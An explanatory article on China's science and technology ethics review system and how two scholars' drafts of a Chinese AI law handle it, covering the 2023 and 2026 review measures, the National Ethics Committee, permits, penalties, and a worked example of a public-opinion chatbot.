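# Ethics review in scholars' drafts of a Chinese AI law

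## China's science and technology ethics review and its national committee

China has no comprehensive law on artificial intelligence (AI), and the government's plans for one have stalled. Groups of scholars have published unofficial drafts of such a law. The main ones are the Model Law, which a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences has issued in three versions since 2023, and the scholars' draft, which seven experts led by Zhang Linghan published in March 2024. On ethics, both mostly refer to China's existing system of science and technology ethics review.

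Ethics review (科技伦理审查) is a check of research and development projects for ethical risk. The institutional ethics committee of the company, university, hospital or institute doing the work reads the project plan and approves it, sends it back or rejects it. For a short list of riskier activities, outside experts then examine the committee's opinion in a second step called expert re-review.

### The legal layers

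The highest-level legal basis for China's ethics review is the Law on Progress of Science and Technology, which was amended in 2021 and took effect on 1 January 2022. Article 103 covers ethics review. In China Daily's English version, *Law of the People’s Republic of China on Scientific and Technological Progress* (2021), it begins: "The state establishes a scientific ethics committee." Its second paragraph requires research institutions, universities, enterprises and public institutions to set up a review mechanism and "carry out ethics review of scientific and technological activities". The article does not set a procedure or mention AI. Article 107 prohibits research, development and commercialisation that compromise scientific ethics, and Articles 112 and 113 provide for sanctions, though neither specifies the amount of a fine.

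In March 2022, the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published a translation in 2025. The Opinions require organisations working in AI, life sciences and medicine to have ethics committees. During the five-year plan for 2021 to 2025, the authorities were also to concentrate on legislative research into ethics in those three fields and to "promote the upgrading of important S&T ethics norms into laws and regulations". The text doesn't specify which norms are important or promise an AI law. By the end of 2025, the detailed rules on AI ethics were still ministry-level rules.

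In September 2023, the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies, including the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, home of the Model Law team, issued trial measures that set the working procedure for ethics review in every field of science. The measures, available in English as CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), took effect on 1 December 2023. They govern committee membership, review steps and the handling of violations. An annex lists seven activities that need expert re-review. Four concern biology and brain implants, and the other three cover systems that merge people with machines, algorithms able to mobilise public opinion, and highly autonomous decision-making in dangerous settings.

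On 20 March 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments signed the Measures for AI Science and Technology Ethics Review and Services (Trial), which took effect on the day of issue. Xinhua reported the announcement on 3 April in *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). The Institute of Physics, Chinese Academy of Sciences, reprinted the Chinese text, which has 37 articles, in the bulletin *清风物语* (2026). In a newspaper article, *加强人工智能科技伦理治理 保障产业高质量发展* (2026), the ministry explained that the 2023 measures remain the general rules, while the 2026 measures adapt the scope, the application file, the points of review and the simplified procedure to AI. Under Article 35, the 2023 measures also apply where the 2026 measures leave a gap. Wei Yiming, an industry expert quoted in Yao's *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (2026), gave AI's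 rapid iteration and its spread across sectors as reasons for a separate set of rules.

### The National Ethics Committee

The National Science and Technology Ethics Committee (国家科技伦理委员会, also translated as "Commission") is older than all four of these texts. The Central Committee for Deepening Overall Reform, a Party body, approved the plan for it on 24 July 2019, according to China Daily's *国家科技伦理委员会(guójiā kējì lúnlǐ wěiyuánhuì)* (2019). A month later, the authorities had released no details. In *Ethics body set to improve oversight of tech*, Zhai Xiaomei, deputy director of the health commission's expert committee on medical ethics, told Wang (2019) that people had long called for a top-level committee to unify the supervision of research.

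The 2022 Opinions made the National Ethics Committee responsible for guiding, coordinating and promoting a national system of ethics governance. The Committee was to draw up a list of activities with high ethical risk, and ministries and local governments were to report to it regularly. The Ministry of Science and Technology ran its secretariat, while its member institutions wrote the norms and oversaw reviews within their own remits. At that stage the Committee also reviewed rules before ministries issued them. The notice that opens the National Health Commission's February 2023 measures on medical research, *涉及人的生命科学和医学研究伦理审查办法*, records that the Committee had deliberated on and passed the measures and that the State Council had consented.

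The next month, the 2023 reorganisation of Party and state bodies created a Central Science and Technology Commission to put the Party leadership in direct charge of science policy, according to CSET's translation of the *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions*. The National Ethics Committee became an "academic and professional expert committee" under that Commission and was no longer a decision-making and coordinating body of the State Council. South China Morning Post's *China’s Communist Party to take science and tech reins* also reported that the new Commission would take over leadership of the ethics committee.

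Later documents reflect the National Ethics Committee's narrower role. The covering notice in the Ministry of Science and Technology's *科技伦理审查办法（试行）* (2023), the general review measures published that September, records the consent of the Central Science and Technology Commission but does not mention a vote by the Committee. Under Article 40, the ministry should listen to the Committee's professional and academic advice on important questions of oversight. The ministry itself publishes the list of activities that need expert re-review, although the 2022 Opinions had assigned the Committee to draft a high-risk list. The 2026 measures do not mention the Committee.

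Institutional ethics committees review individual projects, and none of the four texts assigns this work to the Committee. A company seeking approval for a model applies to its own committee or to an outside body it commissions. Ministries and provincial departments supervise these committees and organise expert re-review. Under Article 29 of the 2026 measures, the science ministry guides ethics oversight nationally, the industry ministry leads on AI together with other departments, and each remaining ministry or province supervises its own sector or territory.

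### A review under the April 2026 measures

Article 2 of the measures limits AI ethics review to research, development and similar activities within China that may create ethical risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development, plus any activity for which other rules require a review.

Article 9 of the 2026 measures makes universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies responsible for reviewing their own AI work. They must set up an AI ethics committee in line with Article 4 of the 2023 measures. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which includes a full English translation, reads this as a duty on all organisations that develop AI. The duty is somewhat narrower, because Article 4 requires a committee only where an organisation's AI research involves ethically sensitive areas and lets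 other organisations decide whether to have one. Article 12 of the 2026 measures also covers organisations without a committee.

Under the 2023 rules, a committee has at least seven members, including people of different genders and people from outside the organisation. Members serve terms of up to five years. The 2026 measures also require experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. The organisation provides staff, offices and money, and must take steps to let the committee work independently. Most members may still be the organisation's own employees, because the rules set no minimum share of outsiders.

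The project leader applies for ethics review. Under Article 12, the application must include a plan covering the funding, how the algorithm works, the data sources, the testing methods, and the intended products and their expected users. It must also include an assessment of ethical risks, a plan for monitoring and controlling them, and a signed commitment to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity. The committee decides whether to accept the application and which procedure applies.

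**Examination.** In the general procedure at least five members meet, drawn from the different areas of expertise. Article 15 directs them to six matters:

- human well-being, including the project's scientific and social value and whether its benefits justify its risks;
- fairness, including the criteria for selecting training data and the safeguards against discrimination and the exploitation of workers or users by algorithms;
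- controllability, meaning robustness in extreme conditions, the ability of users to intervene, and plans for monitoring and emergencies;
- transparency about the system's purpose, logic and risks, and efforts to make it explainable;
- traceability through logs, along with the qualifications of the staff;
- privacy in the collection, storage and use of data.

Answering these questions requires judgment because the article specifies no numerical thresholds or benchmarks. Two committees could therefore reach different decisions on the same model.

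The committee has 30 days after accepting an application to decide, and may extend this in complicated cases. Under Article 16, it can approve the project, require revision and a new review, or reject it. (Geopolitechs translates the second outcome as "approval after modification", but the Chinese text requires another review.) Under the 2023 rules, a decision needs the agreement of two-thirds of the members present. An applicant who objects has three working days to appeal to the same committee, which must make a new decision within seven working days if it finds the grounds sufficient.

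Two or more members can handle a case under a simplified procedure if the risks do not exceed those of daily life, if an approved plan changes only slightly, or if a project under follow-up review has had no major adjustments. The case returns to the general procedure if there is a negative opinion, a doubt or a disagreement. In a public emergency, Article 27 limits the whole review to 72 hours as a rule, and the stage before any expert re-review to 36 hours.

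The annex to the measures takes three activities that require expert re-review from the 2023 list almost word for word. They are developing human–machine systems that strongly influence behaviour, emotions or health; developing models, applications and systems that can mobilise public opinion and steer social consciousness; and developing highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with safety or health risks. The industry and science ministries can adjust the list.

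An organisation applies for re-review once its own committee has given a listed project preliminary approval. Enterprises owned by the central government and institutions directly under central bodies apply to the relevant ministry, and all others apply to the provincial department. The authority convenes a panel of at least five experts, and the 2023 measures exclude members of the committee that handled the case. The panel checks whether the first opinion complied with the rules and assessed the risks reasonably. It decides yes or no by a two-thirds majority, and the authority passes on the result within 30 days. The institutional ethics committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion, so formal approval still comes from inside the organisation or from its service centre.

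The committee reviews approved projects again, generally at least every 12 months, or every six months for listed activities, and can suspend or end a project. If the risks of a listed activity change in a major way, it needs a new review and a new expert re-review. Organisations register their committees and listed projects on a national platform and file yearly reports there.

Provinces and ministries may establish AI ethics review and service centres at existing organisations. A centre reviews projects for clients that have no committee or whose committee cannot handle the review, and it offers training and advice. Authorities may also entrust it with expert re-review, but a centre may not re-review a project it has already reviewed. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reported that the industry ministry began a pilot programme in May 2026 to find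 out how review and services can work in practice. The pilot is in the provinces that host national pilot zones for AI.

The measures contain no penalties of their own. Under Article 32, the authorities punish violations through the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law, the Law on Progress of Science and Technology and other rules. The 2023 measures list typical offences, including forging an approval, starting without one, going beyond what was approved, and running a listed project without expert re-review.

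If a company skips a review but breaks no rule on data or network security, the most likely basis for a penalty is the Law on Progress of Science and Technology. Its Articles 112 and 113 allow the authorities to order corrections, recover public funds, confiscate illegal gains and temporarily bar the offender from publicly funded projects. Because much of this applies to state-funded research, a company training a model with its own money has less to fear, although Article 112 also allows other administrative penalties and a temporary ban on applying for research permits in serious cases.

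### Changes from the consultation draft

In August 2025, the industry ministry had published a draft for comment, which CSET translated as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). The periods for decisions, appeals and follow-up did not change from the draft, nor did the substance of the re-review list, but several other provisions did.

| Article | August 2025 draft | Final measures |
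|---|---|---|
| 3, principles | Included respect for intellectual property and stronger accountability | Omits both and adds protection of privacy and security |
| 9, committees | Obliged only organisations with the "necessary prerequisites" to set one up | Refers to Article 4 of the 2023 measures, without that proviso |
| 11, service centres | Listed review, training and consultation | Adds re-review and forbids a centre to do both for one project |
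| 12, application | Required an assessment of risks from intended use, misuse and abuse | Requires an assessment of risks from the expected application, plus monitoring and early-warning measures |
| 15, matters for review | Five points, with well-being inside the last | Six points, with well-being first and privacy as a separate point |
| 32, sanctions | Named only the Law on Progress of Science and Technology | Also names the three laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information |

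Most of the changes tighten the rules. The change to Article 9 matters most for companies, because an organisation can no longer cite a lack of means as a reason for not having a committee. The change to Article 12 loosens the rules by removing applicants' express duty to assess misuse and abuse, although much of the harm that people can do with a general-purpose model comes from uses its developer never intended. The 2022 Opinions call for preventing the abuse of research results, and a committee can still raise the subject when it examines potential risks, but it is now up to the reviewers to do so.

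### Example: a chatbot able to sway public opinion

If a private company trains a large language model and offers the public a chatbot built on it, with enough reach to sway public opinion, the project falls within Article 2 because it could affect public order. Older internet rules also require providers to have a system for ethics review. The law firm Zhong Lun points out in *Redefining Ethical Boundaries for AI-powered Research* that this requirement appears in Article 7 of both the regulations on recommendation algorithms and those on deep synthesis (the generation of text, sound, images and the like).

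The project leader therefore applies to the company's ethics committee, or to a service centre if the company has none. The reviewers ask, among other things, how the company chose its training data, whether users can control the system, what the company discloses about the chatbot's risks and whether faults can be traced through its logs. They have 30 days to decide. The project is also on the re-review list because the model can mobilise public opinion, so if the reviewers give preliminary approval, a provincial expert panel would normally review it again, which could take up to 30 more days.

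Article 26 may exempt the company from the second stage, expert re-review, if its AI activity is already subject to registration, filing or administrative approval under the rules on deep synthesis, recommendation algorithms or generative AI. Ethical compliance must also be a condition of approval or part of what the regulator supervises. The 2023 measures had a similar exemption but named only administrative approval. The industry ministry presents the 2026 version as a way to reduce the burden on companies.

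The chatbot probably meets the first condition. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026) explains that the deep synthesis rules require providers whose services can shape public opinion or mobilise society to file their algorithms with the authorities. Those rules cover generated text. The second condition is less certain. Zhong Lun wrote of the 2023 rules that a working ethics committee had become a vital criterion when AI companies register their algorithms, which suggests that regulators look at ethics during filing. Geopolitechs writes that companies must submit proof of ethics review with the filing, but no article of the 2026 measures contains that requirement. If regulators accept the filing as sufficient, a chatbot of a type on the list could reach the public with no ethics review outside the company except the one included in the filing.

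The exemption covers only the expert panel's re-review. The company must still obtain its own committee's approval, register the project on the national platform and undergo follow-up reviews about every six months, since those duties apply to every activity on the list. The exemption also depends on the company offering a public service. If the company trained the same model but kept it for internal research, it would have no service to file, and the case for skipping expert re-review would be much weaker.

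## The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences model law, 2023 to 2025

In August 2023, a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published version 1.0 of the Model Law, which came out of the group's ongoing project on AI ethics review and regulation in China. Zhou Hui, deputy director of the academy's research office for cyber and information law, chaired the project and led the drafting team. The State Council had announced a few months earlier that it would work on an AI law.

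DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) prints the Chinese text with an English translation organised by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety group. Only four of the draft's 73 articles deal with ethics review or ethics standards.

The accompanying explanation describes the draft as a reference for legislative work and as a text the team expected to revise, according to Webster and Zhou in *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*, a forum with comments from five specialists. Webster recalls that a government office had earlier asked a team of scholars to work on personal information, and that the team produced a draft law in 2005. The effort then stalled for years, and little of that draft is visible in the law that took effect in 2021.

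### The duty to carry out ethics review

Article 40, a single sentence, requires AI researchers, developers and providers to carry out ethics review "in accordance with relevant national regulations". Companies and research institutions already have this duty under Article 103 of the Law on Progress of Science and Technology. The Model Law extends it to providers, which it defines as individuals or organisations that offer AI commercially or to the public. The extension may have little effect, because the national regulations limit which activities need review. The 2026 measures cover research, development and similar activities, so a firm that only resells access to another company's chatbot might have nothing to submit.

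Because Article 40 refers to other rules, its content would change with them. If version 1.0 had been in force from August 2023, Article 40 would have covered the general review measures issued a month later, and then the 2026 measures on AI, without any amendment. Ministries could also narrow the duty by rewriting their own rules. Hunter Dorwart of the law firm Bird & Bird, writing alongside Webster and Zhou, notes that the draft defers in many places to existing standards and regulations.

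The draft therefore has no review procedure of its own. It sets no rules on who reviews a project, how they vote, how long they may take or when outside experts must look at the case. It does not mention the National Ethics Committee, and version 1.0 does not provide for any other ethics committee.

Other articles in the draft impose direct legal duties on some of the matters that reviewers ask about. Article 35 requires providers to tell users that they are dealing with an AI service and explain how it works. Article 37 requires developers and providers to prevent harmful bias. For products on the negative list, Article 50 requires that people can intervene or take over at any time. A regulator could enforce these duties even if a company's ethics committee had found no problem.

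### The negative list and the permit

Version 1.0 would change ethics oversight most through its permit system. Under Article 23, AI products and services on a negative list need a permit, and all others need only a filing. Article 24 requires the permit before anyone researches, develops or provides a listed product, so the authorities would be involved well before launch.

Under Article 25, the applicant must be a legal person established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge. Item 4 also requires it to have sound systems for quality management, network data security and ethics review. Article 26(5) requires the application to document these systems and their implementation. A company without an ethics review system therefore could not lawfully develop a listed product.

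The condition concerns the applicant's ethics review system and does not expressly require approval of the product. A company might satisfy it with written rules, a functioning committee and records of past cases, even if the committee had not yet examined the product. Officials could read "implementation" more strictly and ask for the committee's approval.

It is also unclear which products would be on the list. Article 23 gives two criteria: the importance of the AI to economic and social development, and the harm that would follow if someone attacked, altered, destroyed, or illegally obtained or used it. The second criterion is mainly about security, so it fits poorly with a hiring system that disadvantages some applicants because of its training data, although fairness is one of the six matters reviewers examine under the 2026 measures.

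Jason Zhou of Concordia AI notes in his comment with Webster that the draft does not explain how the authorities would develop the list or how it would relate to the science ministry's ethics reviews. The draft does not require the negative list to match the ministry's list for expert re-review, so a product could need a permit but no review by outside ethics experts, or the reverse. Mingli Shi, another contributor, warns that a long or vague list could hold back technological progress.

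### The National AI Office

Article 12 creates a National AI Office to take charge of AI development and management. Under Article 51, the Office organises standards for AI ethics, safety and management, and educates the public on ethics. It also investigates violations and decides on permits under Article 27.

The draft does not transfer ethics review to the Office. Article 40 relies on national regulations, so the science and industry ministries could continue to write the review procedure and supervise the committees, while the Office would set ethics standards and punish companies that skipped a review. A company could then be subject to rules from both the Office and the ministries.

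Shi sees the Office as an attempt to avoid what Chinese writers call "nine dragons governing water", in which several agencies claim authority over the same subject. She doubts that creating an agency is enough. The Personal Information Protection Law gave the Cyberspace Administration of China a coordinating role, yet supervision of privacy remained split among several bodies. In her view, the Office would need concrete powers, and the law would have to limit those of existing agencies. Version 1.0 partly meets the first condition by letting the Office investigate and impose penalties. It only requires other departments to cooperate according to their responsibilities, which would leave the ministries' authority over ethics review intact.

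The Office would also hold most of the information. Johanna Costigan, a writer who contributed to the same forum, expects the draft to make AI development more transparent at least to the party-state, "if not to the people". The permit rules support her view, since the applicant sends its ethics documents to the Office while the public sees a permit number on the product. People with doubts about a listed product may ask the Office for an explanation under Article 32, but the draft gives them no right to see the ethics file.

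### Penalties

Article 61 applies to breaches of Articles 34 to 51, which include the duty to carry out ethics review. The Office would warn the company, confiscate its illegal gains, and order it to correct the breach and to suspend or end the product or service. A company that refused to correct the breach would face a fine of up to RMB 1 million, and the people directly responsible would each pay between RMB 10,000 and RMB 100,000.

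In serious cases, the maximum fine rises to RMB 50 million or 4% of the previous year's revenue, and responsible individuals face fines of up to RMB 1 million. The Office could also suspend the business or ask other authorities to revoke its licence. The draft does not specify which maximum applies to a company. The 4% limit is higher for companies with annual revenue above RMB 1.25 billion, and would be RMB 400 million for one with revenue of RMB 10 billion.

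These fines would matter most to companies that fund their own research, because the existing sanctions are less of a threat to them. Article 61 applies regardless of who funds the research.

Two other provisions weaken the threat. Article 55 tells the Office to draw up a list of minor violations that it will not punish. Article 69 treats a violation as minor, and exempts it from punishment, if an evaluation finds the company's compliance programme effective. It does not exclude ethics violations or limit how serious the violation can be. A company whose programme is found effective might therefore skip the ethics review of one model without being fined.

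### The outside body for foundation models

Article 43(6) requires developers of foundation models, which other companies can adapt to many uses, to set up an independent body that supervises the models' research and development. Most of the body's members must come from outside the company. The developer must also publish a social responsibility report every year.

The draft gives this outside body a more independent membership than an institutional ethics committee must have, but no power to approve or reject a project. It does not list ethics among the body's tasks, although the general duty to supervise development could include ethical questions. A foundation model developer would need both this body and ethics review under Article 40.

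Qiheng Chen, another commentator published with Webster and Zhou, sees the special duties as recognition that foundation model providers are gatekeepers for the companies that build on their models. Jason Zhou notes that the draft does not define foundation models, so it is unclear which developers would have to set up the outside body.

### Example: the chatbot on and off the negative list

The company in the earlier example trains a large language model and offers the public a chatbot that can sway opinion. Under version 1.0, the company's obligations would depend heavily on whether the negative list included such chatbots.

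If the AI is on the list, the company needs a permit before it starts development. It sends the Office evidence of its ethics review system, along with a safety assessment, technical documents and proof that it meets the other conditions. The Office makes a preliminary check within 10 working days. If the file is complete, the Office decides within 45 days of accepting the application, and may take 10 more days if necessary. It must give written reasons for a refusal.

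The company must also put the project through ordinary ethics review under Article 40. The draft does not set the order of the two procedures. This could be awkward for a new company, which would have to document how it implements its review system before its committee had reviewed anything.

The permit might even reduce the role of outside experts. The 2023 measures include an exemption from expert re-review, and a Model Law permit would come close to qualifying because it requires an ethics review system. The 2026 exemption is narrower and does not cover such a permit, so the ministries would probably have to extend the exemption. If they did, the chatbot project might no longer go to an expert panel, and officials would instead check the company's review system.

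After launch, the company must apply again if a technical improvement, a new use or a new group of users changes the risks. An adaptation for schoolchildren could change them, and the Office would then re-examine the ethics review system. The Office can suspend the permit after repeated administrative penalties, which could include penalties for missing ethics reviews.

If the company starts without a permit, Article 63 allows the Office to stop the work and impose a fine of up to 4% of the previous year's revenue. The article sets no fixed sum as an alternative, so a start-up with no revenue that year would pay no fine. Article 63 also cites Article 32, on public requests for explanation, although the permit requirement is in Article 24. This looks like a numbering error left over from an earlier text.

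If the chatbot is not on the list, the company needs no permit, but Article 40 still requires ethics review. The company can launch the chatbot once the review is complete and must file with the authorities within 10 working days after the launch. Under Article 44, the filing contains the company's contact details, a description of the product and its algorithms, a safety self-assessment and the information proposed for publication, but not the result of the ethics review.

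Article 44 allows further items if laws or administrative regulations require them. The ethics review measures are ministry-level rules, which rank below both, so the ministries could not use this clause to add the review result on their own. Once the file is complete, the authority must register it within 30 working days.

A company that had skipped the review could therefore submit the same filing as one that had completed it. A complaint or an investigation might expose the omission. Article 46 also requires providers to audit their compliance at least every two years, and a proper audit should reveal a breach of Article 40. But the company arranges the audit itself, and the article does not require it to send the results to the authorities. For a chatbot not on the list, the main change from existing law would be the risk of a later fine for skipping the review.

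### Versions 1.1, 2.0 and 3.0

Version 1.1 followed on 7 September 2023. The law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023), focuses on safety, the division of responsibilities and legal liability, and does not mention any change to ethics review.

Model Law 2.0, published on 16 April 2024, had a wider group of drafters. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reported that they came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and included government advisers on AI legislation. The additions that attracted the most attention concerned industry. Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) highlighted new provisions on open-source communities, training data and the protection of AI-generated output.

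Version 2.0 also added an "AI ethics expert committee", according to *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* by Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), who are also among the drafters of version 3.0. They write that the committee would provide guidance on ethical concerns, and they discuss it together with the proposed national AI authority. This suggests a national advisory body rather than another committee that reviews companies' projects. They do not reproduce the article, explain who would appoint the members, or mention the National Ethics Committee, which has itself been an academic and professional expert body since 2023. If both bodies advised on AI, lawmakers would have to divide the work between them or accept some duplication.

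Version 2.0 kept the permit system. According to Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), the draft separates permits for listed activities from registration for the rest to avoid excessive compliance burdens. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024), the authors' own short description, also presents the negative list as the basis for licensing and registration. Neither summary indicates whether a permit still required an ethics review system.

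Version 3.0 appeared on 29 March 2025 at a forum on AI and the rule of law hosted by a research association of the China Law Society. Yang Xingfang's Legal Daily article *智能向善的新解法* (2025) lists embedding ethics governance in the technology's whole lifecycle among the version's new ideas. In the English edition of June 2025, *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues describe the law more specifically, referring to "ethical review mechanisms throughout the AI lifecycle". Ethics governance could mean little more than staff training and internal principles, whereas a review mechanism implies that someone examines the system.

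Review throughout the lifecycle could go further than the 2026 measures, which require follow-up reviews but are designed around research and development projects. A lifecycle rule might also cover a finished chatbot when its provider offers it to new users or connects it to new tools. The authors' description gives the principle but not the articles that would implement it, so it is unclear which changes would trigger a review, who would conduct it, or whether a negative opinion could take a product off the market.

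Two other additions could support ethics review. Zhou and colleagues list protections for whistleblowers, which could help because a company's employees are often the first to know that a review never took place. They also propose assessing whether new and existing legal instruments still suit the technology and its safety risks. If this assessment covered ministry rules, it could give the authorities a regular opportunity to update the ethics review measures that Article 40 of version 1.0 relied on.

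## The 2024 scholars' draft of an AI law

Seven experts presented the scholars' draft in Beijing on 16 March 2024, a month before Model Law 2.0 appeared. In the English translation that CSET published that May, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*, list the members of the group and their institutions:

- Zhang Linghan, China University of Political Science and Law
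- Yang Jianjun, Northwest University of Political Science and Law
- Cheng Ying, China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry
- Zhao Jingwu, Beihang University
- Han Xuzhi, East China University of Political Science and Law
- Zheng Zhifeng, Southwest University of Political Science and Law
- Xu Xiaoben, Zhongnan University of Economics and Law

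Global Times reported at the launch that scholars usually put forward two or three proposals before China passes an important law, and that all members of this group had worked on legislation before.

### Ethics as the first principle

Article 3 makes ethics the first of the draft's principles. AI development must put people at the centre, respect personal freedom and dignity, and serve the public interest. Developers, providers and users must also "prevent and control the possible ethical risks of AI in accordance with law". This duty is broader than Article 40 of Model Law 1.0, which does not cover users, but it is much vaguer, because Article 3 does not mention ethics review or name any step companies must take.

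Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024) collects short commentaries by six of the drafters and two other scholars. Zhang writes that an AI law should place the "principle of ethics review" ahead of all others, which is a stronger description than the wording of Article 3 supports. Zheng expects any AI law to turn existing experience of ethics governance into general guidance and leave much of the detail open, since the technology changes quickly and lawyers do not yet agree on the basic concepts.

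### Ethics review as part of a safety assessment

Among the duties of developers and providers, only Article 42 mentions ethics review. Before they offer a product or service, they must carry out a safety risk assessment that covers:

- possible bias or discrimination;
- the effects on the public interest and individual rights, and the safety risks;
- whether ethics review was conducted "in accordance with law";
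- whether the protective measures are legal, effective and appropriate to the level of risk.

CSET translates the term as "security risk assessment", but the Chinese word for "security" can also mean "safety". A company may do the assessment itself or hire an outside organisation. It must keep the report for at least three years and repeat the assessment after any significant change to the product.

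The draft makes ethics review one item in a safety assessment, but the duty to conduct the review still comes from other rules, chiefly the Law on Progress of Science and Technology and the ministries' review measures. If those rules do not require a review for a particular product, the assessor can note that none was due. Otherwise, the assessor would check only that the review was lawful, meaning that the right kind of committee approved the project under the right procedure. The assessor would not have to reconsider the committee's reasoning or pass on the risks it had identified.

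The assessment also comes late. The ethics rules require approval before a project starts, whereas Article 42 applies shortly before release. A company that then discovers that nobody reviewed its model's training can still arrange a review, but the research is already over. Article 42 requires the company to record how it dealt with the matter but does not expressly forbid the release.

Cheng, in the same commentaries, reports that companies commonly struggle to separate the assessment of large models from ethics review and find that the two overlap. Cheng wants an AI law to establish a unified system of assessment and review and to make clear which regulators are responsible. Article 42 links the two, but a company would still examine its model for bias twice, once before its ethics committee and once for the safety assessment.

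The draft adds duties for critical AI. Article 50 lists three main groups in this class: AI in critical information infrastructure, AI with a significant impact on rights such as life, freedom and dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of computing power, parameters and use. Laws and administrative regulations can add others. Cheng told Global Times that the draft concentrates on this one class, whereas the European Union's AI Act has four risk levels and prohibits some applications.

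Under Article 54, developers and providers of critical AI must repeat the safety assessment at least once a year, correct any problems promptly and report to the authorities. The article does not restate what the assessment covers, but it uses the same term as Article 42, so the yearly assessment would presumably include ethics review. It could then show whether a company had missed its follow-up reviews under the 2026 measures.

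### Fines for a missing review

Article 82 covers every violation of the law. The authorities would first order a correction, issue a warning and confiscate illegal income. A company that refused to comply would face a fine of up to RMB 1 million. In serious cases, the maximum fine would be RMB 50 million or 5% of the previous year's turnover. The responsible individuals could be fined up to RMB 1 million each and barred from senior posts for a time. For a company with a turnover of RMB 10 billion, 5% would be RMB 500 million, RMB 100 million more than under Model Law 1.0.

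It is uncertain whether these fines would apply to a company that skipped ethics review. If the company carried out the safety assessment and truthfully recorded that no review took place, it arguably complied with Article 42. It broke the ministries' review measures, but Article 82 punishes only violations of the AI law itself.

The authorities could get round this problem by using Article 41, which requires developers and providers to take measures that keep their work in line with "relevant laws and administrative regulations". The review measures rank below both, but Article 103 of the Law on Progress of Science and Technology also requires companies to carry out ethics review. A company could reply that Article 41 exists to prevent safety incidents and that none had occurred. The authorities would have a much easier case against a company that had skipped the safety assessment. Model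 Law 1.0 avoids the difficulty because it directly requires ethics review and sets a penalty for failing to carry it out.

Companies could also receive a lighter penalty or none under Article 93 if they have an effective system for managing AI risks, cooperate with the investigation, correct the violation and accept punishment. Model Law 1.0 is more lenient on this point, since an effective compliance programme is enough to exempt a company.

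### The coordination mechanism and the expert committee

Article 59 of the scholars' draft leaves supervision to the existing departments, each in its own field, rather than to a central regulator like the Model Law's National AI Office. Article 58 adds a national mechanism to coordinate the departments. One of the mechanism's tasks is to work with them on "specific rules and standards" for AI ethics review. The article does not specify who would belong to the mechanism or lead it.

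The draft also does not name the National Ethics Committee. The mechanism in Article 58 would have overlapped heavily with the Committee's work before the 2023 reorganisation, when the Committee still had a coordinating role. It would now overlap mainly with the work of the science and industry ministries, which write the review rules. The mechanism could help the ministries settle disagreements, but the draft does not explain what would happen to their existing powers.

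Article 68 comes closer to the Committee's present role. It requires the departments to set up an expert committee on AI, with specialists in technology, law, ethics, social science and medicine, to provide "consultation, assessment, validation, and other professional support for AI safety work". Ministries deciding whether to add a new type of chatbot to the re-review list could consult both this committee and the National Ethics Committee. The draft has no rule for when the two disagree.

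The Article 68 committee's work would partly overlap with the National Ethics Committee's. It would deal only with AI and its task is safety, although some of its members would be ethicists. The corresponding body in Model Law 2.0 would duplicate more of the National Ethics Committee's work on AI. According to Zhou Hui, who also contributed to the 2024 commentaries, the AI authority would establish that body to study ethical questions and guide ethics review.

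### Research and open-source AI

Article 95 excludes "AI scientific research activities", "free and open-source AI", and personal and family use from the law, and leaves military AI to separate rules. The research exemption is awkward because the existing ethics review rules are aimed at research and development.

Han defends both exemptions in his commentary. He distinguishes pure research from development, by which he means work intended to produce a product or service for others. If the law covered pure research, many university laboratories would have to carry out risk assessments and meet data quality requirements, which he thinks would hold back innovation. On open source, he argues that those who publish a model can hardly control what others do with it, and that extra duties would damage an important part of the industry.

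Only the ethics rules would apply to exempt projects. The general review measures of 2023 cover research that involves people or their personal data, research on laboratory animals, and other work that may create ethical risks for health, the environment or public order. The 2026 measures on AI do not exempt academic research or open-source projects, so a university laboratory that trains a model able to mobilise public opinion would still need ethics review and normally expert re-review.

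The laboratory would not have to confirm in a safety assessment that the review had taken place, and it would not face the fines in Article 82. It could still lose public research money under the Law on Progress of Science and Technology. That is a serious threat to most universities, but less so to a private company that funds a free, open-source model with its own money.

The research exemption might only delay the safety assessment. A company that later turned the laboratory's model into a commercial product would have to carry out the assessment before offering the product, and the assessment would have to cover ethics review. A laboratory that hoped to license its work would therefore have a reason to keep its ethics review records in order.

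Article 95's open-source exemption is broader than the one Han argues for. He wants to exempt the act of providing AI free of charge and as open source, while Article 95 exempts the AI itself, whatever its size. A foundation model large enough to count as critical AI would fall outside the law if its developer released it free and as open source. But Article 90 separately protects providers of open-source foundation models from joint liability for the illegal acts of others. They would have little need for that protection if the law did not apply to their models, so either the drafters intended a narrower exemption or Article 90 concerns open-source models that are not free.

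### Example: the chatbot as ordinary and as critical AI

The company from the earlier examples trains a large language model and offers the public a chatbot that can sway opinion. Its model is not open source, so the exemption does not apply. The existing rules require the company to put the project through ethics review in any case, but its other duties depend on how the authorities classify the AI.

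| | Ordinary AI | Critical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safety assessment | Before release and after significant changes | Also at least once a year |
| Report to the authorities | No general duty | Required for the yearly assessment |
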